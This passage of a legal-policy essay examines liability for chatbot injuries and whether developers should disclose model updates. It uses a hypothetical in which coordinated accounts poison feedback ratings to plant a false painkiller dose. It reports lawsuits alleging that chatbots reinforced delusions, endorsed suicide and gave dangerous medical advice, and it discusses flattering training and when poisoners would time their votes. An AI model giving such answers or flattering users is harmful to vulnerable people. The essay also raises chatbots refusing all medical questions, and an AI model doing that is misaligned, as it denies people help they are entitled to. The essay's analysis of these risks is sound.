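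Two lawsuits against OpenAI are harder for the plaintiffs because the violence came after the conversations. A developer would find it easier to check an answer about a painkiller than to predict a customer's crime. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, brought one of the suits. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss it in favour of a related case that Adams's estate had brought in state court, Courthouse News reported. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the other suit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

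### Chatbot injury cases so far

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, before it reached trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also settled several other families' cases in principle at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The May 2025 ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs, but it does not bind other courts.

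The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and provided information about self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' request for coordination concern deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The families were still fighting the company in court on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

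These lawsuits arose from GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which is written from the plaintiffs' side. OpenAI trained the flattering version of that model partly on users' ratings, so evidence from the suits could show how such training affects vulnerable people. But that version was in general use for only a few days, and a family would have to link it to the conversations in its own case. The suits also concern what ChatGPT told individual users, not organised voting.

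Two newer cases look more like the painkiller example. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led to a delay in seeking care until a massive pulmonary embolism occurred. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, also from Law360, describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. If courts allow these claims, the painkiller reader's chances improve considerably.

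Eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault, so a developer could still blame the 400 accounts.

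The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems. To keep that protection, a developer would have to publish model documentation and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

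### Claims against the 400 accounts

The people who deliberately planted the false dose are the most blameworthy, but each possible claim against them faces a legal obstacle. They probably broke the developer's terms of use, but only the developer can sue for that breach. Defamation does not apply because the false statement is about a medicine, not a person or business.

It is uncertain whether false ratings break computer misuse law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may use a system does not break this rule merely by using it for a bad purpose. The 400 accounts were allowed to use the rating button, like anyone else. Another part of the act covers people who send information in order to damage a computer without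 authorisation, and the act's definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that false ratings damage a model, but this would be a new use of the law.

The reader's best claim may be that the users deliberately spread a lie they knew could injure someone. Each user could answer that their own vote made no difference. Suppose 250 votes were enough to teach the model the false dose, and 400 users voted for it. The model would still have learned it if any one of them had not voted.

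Conspiracy law exists partly to deal with this problem. People who agree to commit a wrong can each be liable for all the harm it causes, and German law similarly makes everyone who jointly commits a wrong responsible for the whole damage. But the reader has to prove the agreement and what each person knew. In *Garcia*, the court said that a claim for aiding someone else's wrong requires actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance. An organiser who wrote "let's get people to overdose" would probably be liable, but somebody who clicked on a link because a friend promised a funny chatbot trick might not be.

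Identifying these people could be impossible if they used false names or if the developer had separated the ratings from the accounts. It may not be worth the expense either. If 400 people shared a $120,000 loss equally, each would owe $300, far less than it would cost to find and sue them.

Courts also have to avoid punishing lawful protest. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi sued the organisers and supporters of a boycott by Black customers. The US Supreme Court held that the peaceful boycott was protected expression, and that participants were not liable for other people's violence merely because they belonged to the same group. Gig workers who coordinate their ratings to protest against low pay would have a good argument for similar protection, unlike people who lie about a safe dose. A broad law against "coordinated manipulation" could easily cover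 both groups.

### A clinic that can't see the update

Suppose the reader got the false dose from a chatbot on a clinic's website. The clinic is the deployer. It bought access to the developer's model, put its own name on the chatbot and received no notice of the update.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions a 2023 incident in which an American eating-disorder charity withdrew a chatbot that had told a person with anorexia how to cut calories. The charity complained that its supplier had added generative AI without the charity's knowledge, but the supplier maintained that it had kept to the contract.

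Under the EU directive, a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on it is liable as one, even if it can't see or control the updates. The clinic could therefore be liable because its name is on the chatbot. The reader could claim the full amount from either the clinic or the developer. If the clinic paid, it could try to recover the money from the developer under national law. A clinic that only linked to the developer's own chatbot, under the developer's name, would be much less likely to be liable.

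American law is more favourable to the clinic. Courts generally do not treat doctors and hospitals as sellers of the products they use to treat patients, so the reader would usually have to prove negligence. The clinic would have a good defence if it had chosen a reputable developer, tested the chatbot and received no complaints, but a poor one if it had never asked the chatbot a medical question or had ignored an earlier patient's warning.

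A deployer can't simply blame the chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

### The painkiller case in Lithuania and California

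Suppose the developer releases the retrained model in February 2027 and the reader lives in Lithuania, which has already adopted the new rules. The reader loses €60,000 in medical costs and wages and suffers pain that the court values at €100,000. The court finds the reader 25% at fault for ignoring the packet. If it accepts that the false dose is a defect in the chatbot, the reader can recover 75% of €160,000, or €120,000, from the developer or the clinic. The reader does not have to find the 400 accounts, and their share of the blame does not reduce the award. The developer's main defence would be that the dose was mere information, which the court would probably reject.

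In California the result is harder to predict. The reader would first have to overcome any Section 230 immunity defense and then avoid the reasoning in the mushroom case. The negligence claim seems stronger than the product claim, because medicine doses are an obvious thing to test. It would probably survive a motion to dismiss, and the developer would then have good reason to settle.

Suppose the case went to trial anyway, with the same losses in dollars. The jury assigns 25% of the fault to the reader, 30% to the developer, 45% to the accounts and none to the clinic. California lets an injured person collect all of the recoverable financial losses from any defendant at fault, but each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain. The developer would therefore owe

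0.75 × $60,000 + 0.30 × $100,000 = $75,000.

The account holders would owe the remaining $45,000 for pain, but the reader would probably never collect it. In Lithuania, the developer or the clinic would bear that loss.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That person then has a financial reason to take only those precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

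Suppose, with invented figures, that a false dose has a 2% chance of getting into the model in any year and would cause injuries costing $6 million, for an expected harm of $120,000 a year. For $50,000 a year, the developer could test answers about common medicines before each update and catch 80% of such errors. This would prevent $96,000 of expected harm, which is more than the test costs. If 500 clinics each spent $1,000 a year on their own tests, they would spend $500,000 to prevent at most $120,000 of expected harm.

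The people behind the 400 accounts could have prevented the injury simply by not lying, but the threat of liability does little to deter people whom nobody can identify. The reader could also have checked the packet in a few seconds. That is a reason to reduce the compensation but not to excuse the developer, since people ask chatbots about medicines because they are unsure. The developer is therefore the party that could have prevented the injury most easily among those the law can reliably reach.

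By the same reasoning, the developer has less responsibility for the wrong answer about the bakery. It can check a few thousand medicine doses against official labels, but checking claims about every small business before each update would cost far more. For the bakery, correcting the answer after a complaint may be the cheapest precaution.

Critics worry that developers would respond to liability by making their products less useful. A chatbot that tells millions of people the right dose earns its developer little extra money, while one wrong dose could cost the developer a great deal. The developer's safest choice might be to have the chatbot refuse all medical questions, even if this left the public worse off. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that early victories such as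 *Garcia* may give plaintiffs false hope. The concern about lost benefits is reasonable, but it better supports limiting liability to errors that a sensible test would catch than abolishing liability.

Hindsight is a harder problem. After an overdose, testing the system on painkillers looks like an obvious precaution, even if the developer had thousands of other subjects to check. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the risk in advance, 24% thought so, compared with 57% of those who knew a flood had happened. A jury deciding whether a developer was negligent could make the same mistake. The EU directive avoids part of this problem because courts don't have to decide whether the developer was careless, but judges still have to decide how much safety the public could expect.

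Small developers would also find liability harder to bear. A test that costs $50,000 a year is trivial for OpenAI and perhaps ruinous for a company with five employees, and insurance may be expensive for a company without a safety record. The directive offers such companies limited help. When a larger company builds a small company's software into a product, the two can agree that the larger company will not try to recover compensation from the smaller one. An injured person can still sue the small company directly.

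## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose updates

Under the EU's new liability directive, an injured person can make a developer hand over its records of an update, but only after the harm. Supporters of a disclosure duty want developers to release some of that information earlier, while a clinic, for example, could still test the new version. Opponents reply that few people would read the notices, and that the duty would be expensive and might help manipulators. Both sides have evidence, but most of it concerns changes whose cause is unknown outside the company, and little concerns training on users' ratings.

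### Evidence that models change without explanation

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-cited study now mainly of historical interest, compared how accurately the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 judged whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly all of the 1,000 composite, so it did no better than chance. The March version had worked through the problem in steps, as the prompt asked, while the June version usually just answered. The drop may therefore reflect the skipped steps more than a loss of ability, but software that depended on those steps would have failed either way. OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so customers could compare them, but they had no explanation of what had changed.

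Researchers have since found changes in models that kept the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, in which a simulated user drifted towards delusional ideas. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. The comparison covered only 14 opening prompts, the change was an improvement, and OpenAI's name for the model ended in "latest", which warns customers to expect updates. Even so, anyone who relied on the August result in October would have misjudged how the model behaved.

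Developers offer dated versions so that a model's behaviour stays the same, but a date may not guarantee this. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 play a venture capitalist 5,400 times in September 2025 and again a year later. The pitches differed only in the founder's name and university. In both years the model offered more money to founders from elite universities. In the first year it also favoured founders with French names over those with white American names, but this preference had disappeared by the second. The overall pattern differed significantly between the years, though no single difference passed the study's strictest test. Facchini can't tell why it changed, but one possible reason is that OpenAI adjusts its computing infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output.

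*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the broadest survey, sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten companies. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to the next fragment of text and treated a large, lasting jump as a suspected change. It found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same. Two hosting companies declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

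These studies show that an outsider can often detect a change without being able to explain it, which is a good reason to ask the developer. None of them traces a change to users' feedback.

### Who would use the information

Deployers have the most practical need for disclosure. A company usually decides when to install a new version of an ordinary software component, but the developer of a hosted model can replace it without asking. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down the behaviour they need, test each area of risk separately, and refuse any update that fails. A clinic, for example, would test answers about medicine doses separately, so that better answers about opening hours couldn't hide a dangerous error about a dose. But the clinic can refuse an update only if the developer keeps the old version running, so it needs advance notice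 and a period when both versions are available.

Facchini read the policies of five developers and one hosting company and found that their notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. None of their contracts guaranteed a notice period for a particular model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice, although their policies said six. OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not explain the shorter period. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so they may still be relying on an audit after the model it describes is no longer in use.

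Researchers and regulators have a similar problem with safety reports. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) graded nine developers on their public documents. One researcher did the scoring and another checked the evidence. Eight developers kept a change log, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behaved. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. The technical obstacle seems surmountable, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents.

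A person injured by a false answer needs to know which version of the model gave it. The reader who took too much painkiller might have a screenshot of the false dose, but it probably wouldn't show the exact model. Facchini proposes that every response sent through an API should identify the model that produced it. If chatbots showed the public the same label, the reader's lawyer could ask for that version's training records and test results. The baker could collect labels from customers to see whether only one version made the false claim.

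People can't meaningfully agree to training they don't know about, and testimony in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* warned that developers are training on chatbot users' data "without oversight". This argument from consent supports giving people a clear description of the practice before they decide what to type, but telling them the date of the latest update would add little.

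### EPIC's model bill

The most detailed American proposal on consent is *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill that Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. It would require a company to get an adult's affirmative consent before training on that adult's chats. It would also bar the company from training on the chats of anyone it knew, or should have known, was under 18.

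The company would have to ask for consent separately from its general terms, and refusing could take no more steps than agreeing. It could not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing. An injured user could sue for at least $5,000 per violation. A pop-up with the training switch already on, like Anthropic's in 2025, probably would not meet the consent requirements.

The bill does not mention ratings. A thumbs-up alone may not count as information "provided to a chatbot", but a developer that trains on the rated conversation would need consent. The bill makes an exception for changes that address identified risks of harm to users. This would let a developer learn from a dangerous answer without first asking permission, but a company might describe many ordinary improvements as safety work.

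The bill by Winters and colleagues would also require risk assessments and public information about each chatbot every month. The state's attorney general or another authority would write rules on what these must contain. Those rules could require the date and test results of every update, but the bill itself does not.

Like opt-outs, a consent rule could make the bakery attack easier, because all 400 accounts would agree to training while many honest users might ignore the request. Developers would still have good reasons to ask for consent, but they would also need better defences against coordinated ratings.

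The bill's liability rule would help the painkiller reader, because it makes a company liable for an injury to a user even if the company took all reasonable care. The clinic could be liable too, since the bill covers anyone who makes a chatbot available. The rule would not help the baker unless the baker had been a user.

Legislators introduced the bill first in Vermont, according to EPIC, and then in other states. Winters testified for two related bills in Maryland (*Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*). EPIC (2026) announced a federal version, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on 9 July. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Like the AI LEAD Act, the federal bill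 will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Other proposals protect only children's data. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which EPIC endorsed, would ban companies from training chatbots on minors' personal data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) reports that a small group of state bills would restrict training on minors' data, and cites Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont as examples of states with training-data restrictions.

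### Notices that nobody reads

Maryland's bills would have made chatbots remind users every hour that they were talking to a machine. Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology industry association, objected that there was no evidence that repeating the reminder improves understanding or safety. The objection also applies to update notices, although the reminders did not concern updates.

One argument against a duty to disclose updates is that most users would probably not read an email announcing that a chatbot has changed. Research on privacy notices supports this. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing so. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed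 terms that included giving up their first-born child as payment.

A notice can still work if a few people read it or if publishing it changes how the company behaves. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit that did not require everyone to read every notice. In a 2010 study of software flaws, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

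The comparison with model updates is imperfect, because a breach or a flaw is a known problem and most updates are probably harmless. It still suggests sending notices to people who can act on them, such as a clinic that can run its medicine tests, rather than to patients, who can do little with them.

### Secrets, costs and manipulators

Companies worry about revealing trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned senators that mandatory audits under a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, could expose proprietary information. An update notice could reveal much less, such as a date, the name of the changed component and the results of a published test. The weight a developer gives to user ratings is more sensitive, but the developer could share it with a regulator in confidence.

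In the United States, companies can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak. TechNet, another industry group, raised this objection to a Maryland bill requiring a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Since *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, states have had more freedom to make companies state plain facts in commercial speech than contested opinions. The date of an update is a plain fact, but a requirement to say that the update made a chatbot less safe would be easier to challenge.

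The burden of a disclosure duty depends mostly on what the developer has to test. TechNet (2026) called monthly testing with published results "technically impractical" because users can raise unlimited topics, and predicted "checkbox exercises". TechNet is right that no test could cover everything, but Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before release and could probably publish those results automatically with little extra work. Reading the results would take more effort than publishing them, and most people would need a daily or weekly summary.

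Chamber of Progress also argued that publishing test results could expose the weaknesses the tests were meant to find. Publishing update dates could help manipulators too. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, lightly planted backdoors faded after further rounds of clean training, so manipulators would want to vote shortly before an update. A developer can reduce this risk by announcing updates when it releases them and keeping its data-collection schedule private.

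Keeping the release dates secret as well would achieve little. Tracking a model with the hourly "x" test costs about 14 cents a year, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. An organised group could therefore detect many updates without being told, while the baker is unlikely to try. Security researchers who find a specific weakness commonly tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix the problem, often 90 days. A developer that discovered poisoned ratings could similarly correct the answer and tell the baker before describing the attack publicly.

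### Deciding what counts as an update

Laws often use phrases such as "material change" without specifying how to measure one. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the duty to the kind of change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals on fixed tests would require a new safety evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift across many prompts would require new documentation. If the developer changed a component such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the search tool, it would have to log the change.

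OpenAI's Sunday-night edit would therefore need an entry even though the weights stayed the same. A new post on a website the chatbot searches would not need one, because the developer had changed nothing. Abraham and Bucknall admit that their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and that a developer could keep its model's answers to the test questions steady while its other answers changed. They suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders test the model with secret ones.

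Any disclosure threshold also has to allow for chance variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that in the 2023 study, the same version of a model contradicted itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. If a law required a notice whenever 5% of answers changed, a developer might have to announce an update when the model had not changed. The developer should first measure how much the old version's answers vary.

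Whether an update must be disclosed also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose each update changes 1% of the answers on a fixed test, after allowing for chance, and changes different answers each time. A developer that compares each version with the one before will never reach a 5% threshold, but one that compares each version with the last one it announced will cross the threshold at the sixth update, about 30 hours after that announcement at Composer's pace.

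A duty to report only known effects would also reward developers for not testing for others. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not measure flattery, so the company would have had no effect on flattery to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a short list of tests, such as tests on medicine doses, and letting developers add their own.

### Six designs compared

The designs below differ in who receives the information and when. Each one meets some of the objections.

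| Design | Audience and timing | Objection it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | Users, before they type | Cost and trade secrets, because one general statement covers many updates | Gives no dates or effects |
| Public change log | Anyone, at release or soon after | Unread notices, because researchers and journalists can search it, and manipulators, because it gives no advance warning | Misses effects the developer did not detect |
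| Advance notice to business customers | Deployers, before the switch | Unread notices, because the recipients have a reason to test | Can delay urgent repairs |
| Confidential filing | A regulator, at release or soon after | Trade secrets and help to manipulators | The public depends on the regulator to read it |
| Pre-declared range of change | A regulator or deployers, before the first update | Frequent updates and the definition of an update | Covers only what the developer chose to measure |
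| Report after an incident | A regulator, affected people or the public, after harm | Cost, because it leaves out harmless updates | Comes too late for the first victim |

A legislature could combine several of these forms of disclosure. For Composer, a pre-declared range with a public log seems more sensible than an email every five hours. The clinic would benefit most from advance notice, while the baker needs a dated log and a quick correction. A regulator investigating the painkiller case would want a filing that showed how the developer had used ratings.

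A rule requiring advance notice needs an exception for emergencies. If OpenAI had been required to give customers 30 days' notice before it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, that version would have stayed in use for another month. A law could let developers make urgent repairs immediately and explain them within a few days. It would have to define "urgent" narrowly, or companies could use the exception for routine updates.
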